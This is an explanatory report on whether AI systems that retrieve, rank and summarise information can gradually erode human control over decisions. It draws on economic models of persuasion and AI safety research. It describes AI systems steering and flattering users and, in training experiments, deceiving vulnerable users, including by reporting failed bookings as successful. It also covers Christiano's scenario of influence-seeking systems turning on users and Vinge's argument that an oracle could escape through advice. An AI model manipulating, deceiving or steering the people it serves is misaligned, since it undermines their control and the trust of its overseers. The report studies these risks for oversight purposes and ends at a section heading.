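# Can an AI system that mediates information flows gradually erode human control over decisions?

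## The question and what losing control would mean

People increasingly get information through artificial intelligence systems, which search archives, rank what they find and summarise long documents. These systems also recommend a course of action and draft the letter that carries it out. This report calls this arrangement *information mediation*. The concern is that an AI system in this role could gradually come to determine decisions that humans still formally make, without visibly seizing power and perhaps without any aim of its own.

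In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an official in a public works ministry approves or rejects projects such as bridges and flood barriers. The file on one barrier contains thousands of documents, including soil surveys, cost estimates, letters of objection and studies of similar barriers abroad. Nobody could read them all in the time available, so an AI system processes the file and writes a four-page briefing, and the official bases the decision on it.

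The system influences the decision at six points. *Retrieval* determines which documents enter the briefing. If a hydrologist's letter about sinking ground stays in the archive, the official may never learn of it. *Ranking* determines which of the retrieved documents get a paragraph and which get half a line. The *summary* can reduce three pages of detailed alarm to a remark that one expert had concerns about the soil. *Framing* is the choice of wording, so a barrier priced at 540 million against an estimate of 500 million can truthfully be described as 40 million over the estimate or within 8 per cent of it. The last two points are a *recommendation* and a *draft decision*, a letter that lacks only a signature. Throughout, the official keeps *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, but may lose *real authority*, meaning effective control over the outcome.

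Human civil servants also leave things out of briefings, and ministers depended on them long before computers. No official has read everything, so the fair comparison for an AI's briefing is the one a human team would have written.

### Control as setting and getting goals

In most writing on AI and loss of control, "control" means people's ability to constrain, correct or switch off the AI. That sense doesn't fit the ministry case well, because the official can close the program at any moment and may still have lost some control over decisions.

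*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals that only luck could achieve, such as winning a lottery. Command over things is not enough either, which the paper illustrates with a farmer who brings in a great harvest but stays hungry because they cannot cook.

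They name four requirements, the first of which is the ability to set and reset goals. For example, an official who wants fewer flooded homes might set a smaller goal of building a particular barrier, and must be able to drop it if it stops serving the larger goal.

The second requirement is a working control loop. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. The loop has three steps: sensing the relevant part of the world, deciding what to do, and intervening. It then repeats, and the next round of sensing picks up what the last intervention changed.

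The third is capacity, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called "requisite variety". A heater too weak for a blizzard will fail however good its thermostat is. Chin and colleagues distinguish the capacity a system has from the capacity it uses. The ministry may have every legal power to commission a second soil survey, but that power is worth little if nobody ever uses it.

The last requirement is that the parts pursue goals that serve the whole. In one example, a delivery company offers drivers a bonus for delivering all their parcels in a day but measures delivery by barcode scans at the address, so a driver can scan each parcel there and keep it. An AI system shows the same kind of failure, called *misalignment*, when it pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intend.

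Information mediation affects sensing first. The official can reason without error and still approve a barrier on sinking ground, because they never learned that the ground was sinking. The gaps can also be systematic. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that reviews its routes using only data from its timetable app. Elderly passengers rarely use the app, so every review leaves them out, and the company cuts the routes they ride.

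Damage at this step affects other steps. If the same AI system later writes the review of how the barrier performed, the official loses the usual way to discover that the first briefing was poor. Goals can also shift, because people revise what they want based on what they think is possible. The recommendation and the draft letter directly affect the deciding step, but by then the earlier steps have already shaped how the official sees the project.

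An AI system in the same position in the loop can also increase human control. Chin and colleagues point to AI that improves sensing, such as systems that find tumours or illegal deforestation. If a briefing system finds the hydrologist's letter when tired staff would have missed it, the official has more control than before.

### Losing control without anyone gaining it

Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control without an AI gaining any. Suppose the ministry's retrieval tool handles handwriting badly and so drops most letters from elderly residents. More projects then go wrong, and no person or machine benefits.

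A real case comes close. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans thought mocked the democracy movement. According to the company, staff had asked a generative AI tool for a rhyme. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval, some without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan afterwards without submitting it for approval. The chief executive lost the job over it. The AI tool gained nothing, and much of the failure was ordinary office negligence.

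This definition is so broad that, as Chin and colleagues accept, people have been losing control to some degree for as long as they have had institutions. Applied loosely, it would make the answer yes before anyone had looked at an AI system. Chin and colleagues therefore ask each time *who* has lost control and *at what level*. A delivery company that loses one truck sends another, but if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company itself has lost control of its deliveries. Similarly, an official can misjudge a barrier while the ministry keeps control of flood policy. The worry about erosion concerns the higher level, in this case the ministry's control of policy.

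### Delegation, helpful influence and loss of control

An official who signs whatever the system drafts may be in any of three different situations, and someone who saw only the signatures could not tell which.

One is delegation, in which the official lets the system settle small repairs, reads a sample of its decisions each month and could take the work back. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock without directing each sheep. People often keep control at a higher level by giving it up at a lower one. But the official must be able to revoke the arrangement in practice, which requires staff who still know how to do the work, records they can follow, and someone in a position to notice when to revoke it. An arrangement that was revocable in its first year may not be in its tenth, even though nobody chose to make it permanent. A simple mathematical model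 of reliance can describe that drift.

The briefing may also change the official's mind for the better. When a navigation system detects a closed road and the driver takes another route, the driver has more control over arriving on time. Evidence that AI advice changes decisions therefore does not by itself show harm. The harmful kind of influence is *steering*, which moves a person's choice towards an outcome they would not have chosen with full information and time to reflect, whether or not anyone intends it. Steering is hard to detect because nobody observes the choice the person would have made. An experimenter can approximate that choice with a comparison group, which a ministry usually lacks.

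Loss of control is recurring steering or error that the people affected can no longer detect or correct in practice. One bad approval does not qualify. The threshold is a matter of degree, and any account that sets it at a single decision or percentage deserves suspicion.

### Sudden takeover and gradual erosion

Gradual erosion of human control happens on no particular day, unlike the familiar scenario in which a powerful system takes its makers by surprise. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science, makes a related distinction between "active" and "passive" loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop overseeing because they trust the results and nothing obliges them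 to check. Researchers have focused more on unintended active scenarios than on any other kind. The 2026 edition lists threats to human autonomy among the systemic risks, according to heise's news article *AI Safety Report 2026*.

The distinction between active and passive loss of control does not always match the one between fast and slow. A system that slanted its briefings to pursue some aim of its own would undermine control actively but slowly. A slow process can also end abruptly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering paper, contrasts a quick, overt takeover with threats and vulnerabilities that accumulate until a trigger point, when control is lost. Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis of gradual disempowerment also describes a slow process, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through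 piecemeal adoption of AI.

The evidence reflects this imbalance of attention. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the direction and quality of the evidence, not a probability. But they considered only systems that actively resist correction, leaving out the passive and delegated routes. They also graded persuasion, one of the eight properties, "weakly plausible", on thin evidence. Apart from the persuasion grade, their review provides little evidence about the ministry either way.

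### From question-answering machines to *What failure looks like*

In 1993, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued against proposals to confine a superhuman machine, on the grounds that advice alone might be enough for it to escape. He compared the machine to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and can only send them messages. Eventually, he argued, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set the prisoner free.

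A more careful proposal was the *oracle*, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling such a machine and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. An oracle is attractive because it cannot do much directly, but people act on its answers. One hazard the paper examined was social engineering, in which the oracle manipulates the people who consult it. Bostrom later suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agreed. An official could try something similar with briefings from two competing systems, though two systems built in similar ways might well omit the same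 letter.

The oracle debate assumed that a few wary people would consult one extremely capable machine kept under guard. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead imagined useful, unguarded systems spread widely through the economy, and described two ways this could go wrong.

The slow way, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure soon and easily. Persuading a person is easier to measure this way than helping them work out what is true. In the ministry, a supplier can learn within a day whether officials liked a briefing or followed its recommendation, but it may take twenty years to learn whether the barrier works. A supplier who tunes the system on those early reactions will get briefings that officials like and follow. Christiano describes investors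 surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have had an impact, and says there may be no particular moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

The other way ends with a "bang". Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. At first they would gain it by being useful, for example by offering sensible policy recommendations so that more people consult them, and they would turn on their users only once recovery had become impossible. Christiano also allowed for a bloodless variant, in which leaders with nominal authority give an order and find that the automated institutions beneath them do not carry it out. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he added that once people had delegated enough, they could not reverse it, because nearly all of those doing the world's work would by then be AI systems that would not want them to.

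All of this is argument without data. Christiano conceded that any precise vision of catastrophe is unlikely to come true, and that in the short term the process would look much like corporate lobbying or any agent serving a principal badly. Institutions have long experience of both, which is the best reason to think they might cope. Christiano replies that human reasoning will eventually fail to keep up with manipulation that improves continuously by trial and error, and much of the disagreement is about whether he is right.

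### What would have to be true

An AI system that mediates information can erode human control over decisions only if several connected claims are true, though some are less strictly required than others. If the system had a very large effect on single choices, its effects would need to accumulate less. If people can easily stop using the system, most earlier damage can still be repaired.

1. Control over the information behind a decision can amount to control over the decision, even when someone else holds the right to make it.
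2. Something pushes the system's output in a consistent direction. Without that, officials could still lose control through sheer error, but nobody could call the resulting decisions the system's own.
3. Briefings, rankings and recommendations move real choices by more than a trivial amount, including among people who have other sources and opinions of their own.
4. The effect lasts or builds up with repeated use and does not simply fade.
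5. People come to rely on the system more, and check it less, than its quality justifies.
6. Leaving becomes so expensive that those who notice a problem stay anyway.
7. The shifts in many separate decisions add up across institutions instead of offsetting one another, and the safeguards in place fail to stop them.

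## How control over information becomes control over a decision

An official can always refuse to sign, but whether refusing makes sense depends on what the official knows. Economists have built several models of the power this gives to whoever knows more. Aghion and Tirole (1997) present the most direct one in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Following the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, they argue that a superior will let a subordinate's proposal stand if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. For this reason, shareholders have limited control over their boards, and top executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

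### Who decides when the official is busy

In the model, a principal and an agent can carry out one project from a list, or none. In the ministry, the official is the principal and the briefing system is the agent. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that carrying out none is better than choosing blindly. The official has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the system has probability e. If the official knows, they pick the project they like best. If only the system knows, it proposes the project it ranks highest, and the official accepts because the proposal is, on average, better than doing nothing. The system's proposal therefore determines the decision with probability (1 − E)e.

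Suppose the system finds the answer nine times in ten (e = 0.9) and the official finds it six times in ten (E = 0.6). The proposal then determines the outcome in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of cases. If E falls to 0.1, that share rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The official's right to decide and the system's ability to find the answer are the same in both scenarios.

A heavier workload is enough to reduce the attention an official gives each file. In the model, the official keeps investigating until the cost of a little more effort equals its benefit, which gives the condition (1 − αe)B = g′(E). Here B is the value of the official's favourite project, and g′(E) is the cost of the last bit of attention. α is the share of B that the official gets, on average, from the project the system would choose, so it measures how closely their interests agree. When the official has m files, the cost depends on the total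 attention spent on them, and the condition becomes (1 − αe)B = g′(mE). If e stays at 0.9, the left side doesn't change, so mE must stay the same too. An official who manages E = 0.6 with one file will manage E = 0.1 on each of six.

The same condition implies that a better system gets less scrutiny. With α at 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the value of checking, (1 − αe), from 0.60 to 0.28, so it is sensible to check less. But the official has to estimate α, and someone who overestimates it will check too little to discover the mistake.

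How much the official loses also depends on α. If the favourite project is worth 1 and we ignore the effort of checking, lowering E from 0.6 to 0.1 reduces the official's expected result from 0.89 to 0.75 when α is 0.8. When α is 0.3, the same drop in E reduces it from 0.71 to 0.34. The same shift in real authority is therefore fairly harmless when α is high and very harmful when α is low.

When subordinates are people, this loss of control also has a benefit, because those who expect to get their way put more effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole show that a well-run organisation will deliberately overload its managers somewhat for that reason. The argument applies poorly to software, since a briefing system does not search the archive more thoroughly when the official stops overruling it. The ministry's benefit is instead that its officials have less to read, which may well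 be worth having.

Urgency, like workload, reduces how much a superior investigates. If a project loses value with every week of delay, the superior investigates only briefly before accepting the proposal, and if α is high enough, they don't investigate at all. Company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

An official who knows nothing about a project still has some power. If one project on the list would do real damage, the official can refuse to sign anything until the system rules that project out with evidence the official can verify, such as the soil survey itself. This works best for hazards the official already knows to ask about.

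Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, although a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. They also suggest looking at whom outsiders try to influence. If contractors start to word their bids for the briefing system and stop caring how the official will read them, they believe the system makes the decision.

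Corporate elections are a large-scale example. Shareholders hold the votes, but they cast most of them on the recommendations of a few commercial advisory firms. *Market for Proxy Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025) models this market with investors who weigh social goals against financial returns differently. In the model, the firms tailor their advice to the average investor, which can push results away from what shareholders would have chosen with full information. This slant arises without anyone trying to seize control of companies, because the firms sell one product to customers who want different things. A supplier of briefing systems to many ministries would be in much the same position.

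### A slanted adviser and an official who knows it

In the cases so far, the system either knew the answer or did not. It can also gain a subtler kind of power by choosing what to find out and report. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how much an adviser could in this way influence a decision-maker who was perfectly rational and knew exactly what the adviser was doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants just verdicts, and the same numbers apply to the ministry.

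Of every 100 barriers that come up for approval, 30 are sound and 70 are not, and the official cannot tell which. The official approves a barrier only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be sound. Without an adviser, they reject every barrier, because each has only a 30 per cent chance of being sound. An adviser that tries to get as many barriers approved as possible reports "sound" for all 30 sound barriers and for 30 of the unsound ones. A barrier reported as "sound" is then exactly 50 per cent likely to be sound, so the official approves all 60.

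| Adviser | Approved | Unsound among them | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Slanted, as above | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Fully informative | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The official knows that half of what they approve is unsound, but approves it anyway because rejecting it would do no better. The adviser could not falsely report "sound" any more often, because the chance that a "sound" report was true would then fall below 50 per cent and the official would stop approving.

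Whether the official has lost anything depends on the comparison. They make 70 correct decisions with or without the adviser, so an audit that compared the share of correct decisions before and after the ministry adopted the system would find no difference. But they make 30 more mistakes than they would with full information, all in the direction the adviser favours. With the adviser, the approval rate rises from zero to 60 per cent, twice what a fully informed official would choose, so the adviser has a great deal of control over what the ministry builds.

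Instead of failing to build 30 good barriers, the ministry now builds 30 bad ones. The arithmetic gives these mistakes equal weight because the official does, but people who buy houses behind a bad barrier might consider building it the more serious mistake. Steering is defined by comparison with the fully informed choice, so this is steering even though the official is no worse off than before.

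The official can make better decisions by setting a stricter standard. If the official insists on a 75 per cent chance that a project is sound, the adviser can add only 10 unsound projects to the 30 sound ones, and the official gets 90 decisions right. The official would accept 50 per cent on any single file, but gains from being known to insist on more. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that, in cases like this one, a decision-maker who could commit to refusing anything short of certainty would force the adviser to reveal everything. An official with a backlog and a minister waiting may find that commitment hard to keep.

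The official's choice is also between yes and no, so a small change in the odds around 50 per cent flips the decision, and the adviser can aim for that threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe another case, in which a lobbyist funds research for a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a scale, much as the official might set the height of a barrier. The lobbyist does best either by revealing everything or by funding no study, depending on how far the lobbyist's own preferred policy moves with the facts. Approvals, shortlists and pass marks are therefore more exposed to this kind of slant than decisions about how much to do.

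One of their results is that anything an adviser can achieve with an elaborate body of evidence, it can also achieve with a bare recommendation that the decision-maker always follows. Retrieval, ranking and summary therefore affect a rational reader's decision only by changing how often each recommendation appears when a project is sound and when it isn't. Removing the recommendation from the briefing would not remove the slant if the remaining evidence still pointed the same way.

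### Controlling the menu

Someone who controls which proposals reach an official can also steer that official's decisions, even if the official knows everything about the proposal in front of them. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums in which an agency that wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the budget reverts to a fallback set by law, which might be last year's budget or nothing. Voters in the model have no uncertainty, so the agency's power doesn't depend on hiding facts.

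Suppose the official would ideally spend 400 million on a barrier, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the only alternative is no barrier, they will accept any price up to 800 million. If an old wall already satisfies them as much as spending 250 million on a new one would, they will accept no more than 550 million. If the old wall already suits them perfectly, the proposer can gain nothing. The proposer can therefore move the result further when the official's fallback is worse.

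Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement that voters will approve, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge in each case. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a replacement more expensive than any of them wants. Romer and Rosenthal argued that the "zero-base" budgeting then before the US Congress, which would have required programmes to justify their funding afresh every few years, could unexpectedly strengthen the agencies. It would make zero the fallback, and nobody wants to see an essential service close.

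A briefing that compares one barrier only with doing nothing puts the official in the voters' position. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the agency's power to obstacles that keep rival proposals out, and AI could help the official here. Engineers used to need weeks to draft an alternative, but an official can now ask for four more in a minute. The official still has to think to ask, and if the same system drafts the alternatives, it still controls which options the official sees.

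### Misleading with true statements

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example never lies, and the agency in the referendum needn't either. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements "paltering". In the ministry, a briefing might report that the contractor has built eleven barriers and that none of them failed last year. Both statements could be true even if the contractor finished ten of the eleven in the past eighteen months and no serious flood has tested those ten.

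A careful reader can guard against omissions by treating silence as bad news. If the official knows that a soil survey exists and the briefing doesn't mention it, they can assume the worst, which gives an adviser that wants approval a reason to mention a good survey. Applying this reasoning to every topic can force the adviser to disclose everything. It fails when the official doesn't know what documents the system had. In a file of several thousand documents, most omissions are innocent, and a reader who treated each one as a warning would never approve anything.

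AI systems increasingly read information before people do, so it matters whether true statements can mislead these systems too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. They used AI in three roles to build a misleading feed. A writer gathered truthful fragments around a rumour, an editor arranged them into a sequence of posts, and a director checked the posts against the source records and asked for revisions. No post presented the rumour as an established fact. Another AI agent, acting as a user's personal analyst, first summarised the feed without knowing which rumour was being tested. It then judged whether the feed supported that rumour.

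Twelve of the fourteen models tested accepted the rumour more than 65 per cent of the time. In one example, posts about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café mentioned hostages at the windows and, separately, a count of 13 people. The agent concluded that there were 13 hostages, though nothing in the feed linked that number to the hostages. The arrangement also mattered. For the rumours about the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, the acceptance rate was 77.0 per cent with the full procedure and 26.8 per cent with a feed that one agent wrote from a single prompt.

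The experiment has clear limits as a guide to the ministry. The feeds were built to deceive, and short posts about breaking news leave more gaps than an engineering file does. Some rumours also turn out to be true, so the agents' error was to treat the posts as conclusive, whatever the facts were. Still, the result means that a contractor might be able to influence a decision without misleading the official directly, by publishing accurate material in an order that leads the ministry's own system to the wrong conclusion. The system, itself misled, would then pass that conclusion on with high confidence.

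As a remedy, Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim, ignoring anything the reader has to assume. Showing agents its assessment improved their accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. A monitor that looked only at which posts moved an agent's belief would not have worked, because valid evidence moved it in much the same way.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

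The figure of 60 approvals depends on three assumptions: the adviser sticks to its reporting rule, the official knows the rule, and the official has no other source of information. Changing any of them changes the result, sometimes in the official's favour.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the adviser chooses its rule in advance and cannot depart from it after seeing a particular file. Human advisers find this hard, which is why the paper's examples rely on legal duties, contracts and published grading policies. Software may come closer to meeting the assumption, because a system with fixed settings applies much the same procedure to every file, whether or not anyone designed that procedure to produce approvals. The supplier can still change the settings at the next update.

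An adviser that can't commit in advance to how it will report can lose its power over the decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed what is now called cheap talk, in which an adviser can make any claim without penalty and the listener knows the adviser's interests. In the ministry example, an adviser that always gains from approval would report "sound" for all 100 projects. The official would ignore it and reject them all, as they did with no adviser. Approvals would fall from 60 to none, and the official would still get 70 decisions right.

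When interests differ only somewhat, some coarse information gets through. Suppose the right height for a barrier could be anything from 0 to 10 metres with equal probability, and the adviser always favours one metre more than the official does. A precise figure would not be credible, because the official would expect the adviser to inflate it. The adviser can credibly convey only whether the right height is below or above 3 metres. The official then builds 1.5 metres or 6.5, the middle of each range. If the right height is exactly 3 metres, the adviser would like 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so it has no reason to misreport heights on either side of 3. If the gap in interests widens to 2.5 metres, the adviser can no longer credibly convey anything about the right height.

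An official who knows that an adviser is biased tends to get less information, but the adviser doesn't gain control of the decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other rules of communication would let their adviser gain more, so 60 per cent is a ceiling. This holds only if the official understands how the reports are produced, a restriction that Kamenica (2019) states explicitly in a later review of the field.

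Few people who read AI briefings are in that position. An official might believe the system is fully informative when it reports "sound" for all 30 sound projects and for 60 of the 70 unsound ones. They would approve 90 projects and get only 40 decisions right, compared with 70 if they rejected everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms the people it is aimed at, limited rationality may be the explanation. For the ministry, a lack of records would also be enough to explain it. An official who saw within a month which barriers had failed would soon correct their view of the system, but a barrier may not face a serious flood for twenty years.

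Putting numbers on any of this also faces a more basic objection. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who applied the model to persuasive AI in *Bayesian persuasion*, expects that listing the possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most real cases. A barrier may hold in most floods but ruin a fishery and cost too much, so "sound" and "unsound" don't cover every possibility, and the official may not have thought of the fishery. The percentages in these examples are best read as showing the direction of the effects.

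Other sources of information often help, but an adviser that anticipates them can adjust its reports and remove the benefit. Suppose the official runs a check that catches one unsound project in three and never rejects a sound one. It catches 10 of the 30 unsound projects that the slanted adviser reports as sound, which raises the number of correct decisions from 70 to 80. If the adviser anticipates the check, it can report 45 unsound projects as sound instead of 30. The check then catches 15, the other 30 get through, and the number of correct decisions falls back to 70.

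Economists have found related effects in other settings. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) showed that an adviser's reports may become less informative when the decision-maker has private information. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which better outside information, or more advisers, leaves the decision-maker worse off because each adviser reveals less. It also identifies settings in which advisers reveal more, so neither result is an argument against having a second source.

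Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) made the best-known case for rival sources in *Advocates*, explaining why an organisation might prefer two partisans to one neutral investigator. Suppose the investigator's reward depends on the final decision. Finding evidence both for and against a barrier tends to leave the decision unchanged, just as finding nothing would, so the investigator has little reason to look for both. Two advocates don't have this problem, since each gains by finding evidence for one side. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis and finds that partisans also cost less to hire than impartial agents. A ministry could copy the arrangement by telling one AI system to find every reason to build the barrier and another to find every reason not to. The argument about pay would no longer apply, but the official would at least see the strongest case against the recommendation.

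The two systems would need to draw on different information. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Park and Squintani (2024) describe a leader choosing between two advisers. One has views similar to the leader's, but information that is imprecise or overlaps with the leader's own. The other is more biased but knows something independent, and can be the better choice. Two systems that each miss the hydrologist's letter one time in ten will both miss it one time in a hundred if their misses are independent, but one time in ten if they rely on the same search index. Hu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they had five AI analysts read the same misleading feed and vote. The majority still accepted the rumour more than half the time, and so did an AI judge that reviewed their reports alongside the original posts.

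## What could cause an AI system to steer people

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the adviser favours approval because the economists assumed it would. A real briefing system could favour approval because its training rewarded briefings that officials liked, because the company that runs it told it to promote certain projects, or because it has aims of its own. The briefings could look identical in each case, but the remedies differ. A ministry can ban paid promotion in its contract, but only the developer can change how it trains the system.

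### Training on approval

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to give answers that people prefer. In a common method, the model writes several answers to a request, people or another model score them, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. This process does not record why an answer scored well, so the algorithm responds to a high score in the same way whatever the reason for it. For example, an official may approve of a briefing because it was accurate, because it agreed with them, or because it left out a letter that would have taken them an afternoon to deal with.

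The model described so far only learns to suit users as they are. It may also learn to produce outputs that change users into people who are easier to satisfy. Whether training rewards this depends on how long a period it takes into account. Suppose a thorough briefing gets a 70 per cent approval rating every month. A smoother one with few caveats gets 65 per cent in the first month, because some officials miss the detail, and 85 per cent from then on, because they have got used to reading less. If the supplier compares only the first month's ratings, it will keep the thorough version. If it runs both for a year and compares the averages, it will keep the smooth version, which averages 83 per cent, even though nobody set out to make officials read less.

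Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described this problem before chatbots were common, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A recommendation system, whose inputs come from its users, does this when it changes what they like or drives some of them away. Some shift is unavoidable, but Krueger and colleagues worried about algorithms that learn to use it to improve their performance.

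The researchers' basic test resembled a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its later self. One action gave more reward immediately, while the other gave less but improved the next round. A program built to maximize only immediate reward should always take the first. But when the researchers added an outer loop, which periodically replaced the worst-performing programs with copies of the best, some programs learned to give up immediate reward to improve later rounds. In a toy simulation of content recommendation, programs under a strong outer loop also improved their scores by changing the users. As a remedy, the researchers rotated programs among environments so that none benefited from changes it had made itself, and the programs then passed the test. A supplier that compares versions of a briefing system by yearly renewals is running a similar outer loop.

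### Learning to target a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, which were played by another language model. The conversations covered therapy-style talk, help with bookings, advice about actions the user was considering, and political questions. Training for higher ratings reliably produced manipulation or deception. Some models learned, for instance, to report that a failed booking had succeeded, or to encourage a harmful habit that the user wanted to keep.

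The researchers then made most users resistant to such tactics. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. This makes the behaviour hard to find. An auditor who read one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of missing every vulnerable user.

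Williams and colleagues tested two standard safeguards, adding safety training and using another model as a judge to filter bad conversations out of the training data. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. The trained models also looked largely normal on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The experiment shows that the incentive is strong enough that a model can learn to act on it, but it cannot show how often companies create that incentive. Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, and companies combine user ratings with many other signals. Officials also differ from people seeking comfort, though an official who rates briefings highly for being short and reassuring would create the same kind of incentive.

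### Sycophancy in systems people use

A milder result of the same pressure is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In the comparisons that developers use as training data, they also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their existing views. Both people and automated scoring models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

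OpenAI accidentally demonstrated the effect in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed poor decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in small trials had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

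OpenAI reversed the change quickly because the flattery was crude and millions of people saw it. Subtler forms have lasted longer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared eleven models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments on personal conflicts, people who received sycophantic replies became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the system again. A 2026 analysis of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models also found higher approval ratings where the potential for disempowerment was greater. Training on such ratings will therefore tend to make the problem worse unless something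 else in the training counteracts it.

Sycophancy on its own steers people in different directions, depending on what they already think. A sycophantic system would give a reassuring briefing to an official who favours the barrier and a worried one to a sceptical colleague. Over a whole ministry the errors might partly cancel out, but they would not if most officials leaned the same way, for example because the ministry promotes people who get things built. Either way, officials would lose a source of correction.

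### Instructions from the company that runs the system

A company can also steer users on purpose, without retraining the model. Most chatbots have a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and users usually don't see. Adding one sentence to it can change the answers that every user gets.

Paid promotion is the most obvious commercial reason to make an AI system steer people. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and promised to label them and keep them separate from the answers. Readers can discount a labelled advertisement beside an answer more easily than a preference inside the answer. Researchers have therefore run an experiment on chatbots that promote sponsored books. In the ministry, an AI supplier with a stake in a construction firm could make the system summarise that firm's bids slightly more favourably than the others.

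The best-documented political cases involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

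An owner can change a chatbot's politics within a day, though not always in the intended direction. In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Its owner, Elon Musk, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low fertility rates instead. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), the New York Times put 41 political questions to different versions of the chatbot. Between May and July, its answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues.

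Governments can give instructions too. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In January 2025 Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and the model refused to engage with about 85 per cent of them. An incomplete answer that seems complete would steer users more than a refusal, because users can at least see from a refusal that something is missing.

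These cases all show that operators can change what a system tells people, but they include no measure of whether readers changed their minds. They also came to light because anyone could question the chatbots and compare the answers, whereas a briefing system inside a ministry has a few hundred users, none of them journalists.

### Values built into the model

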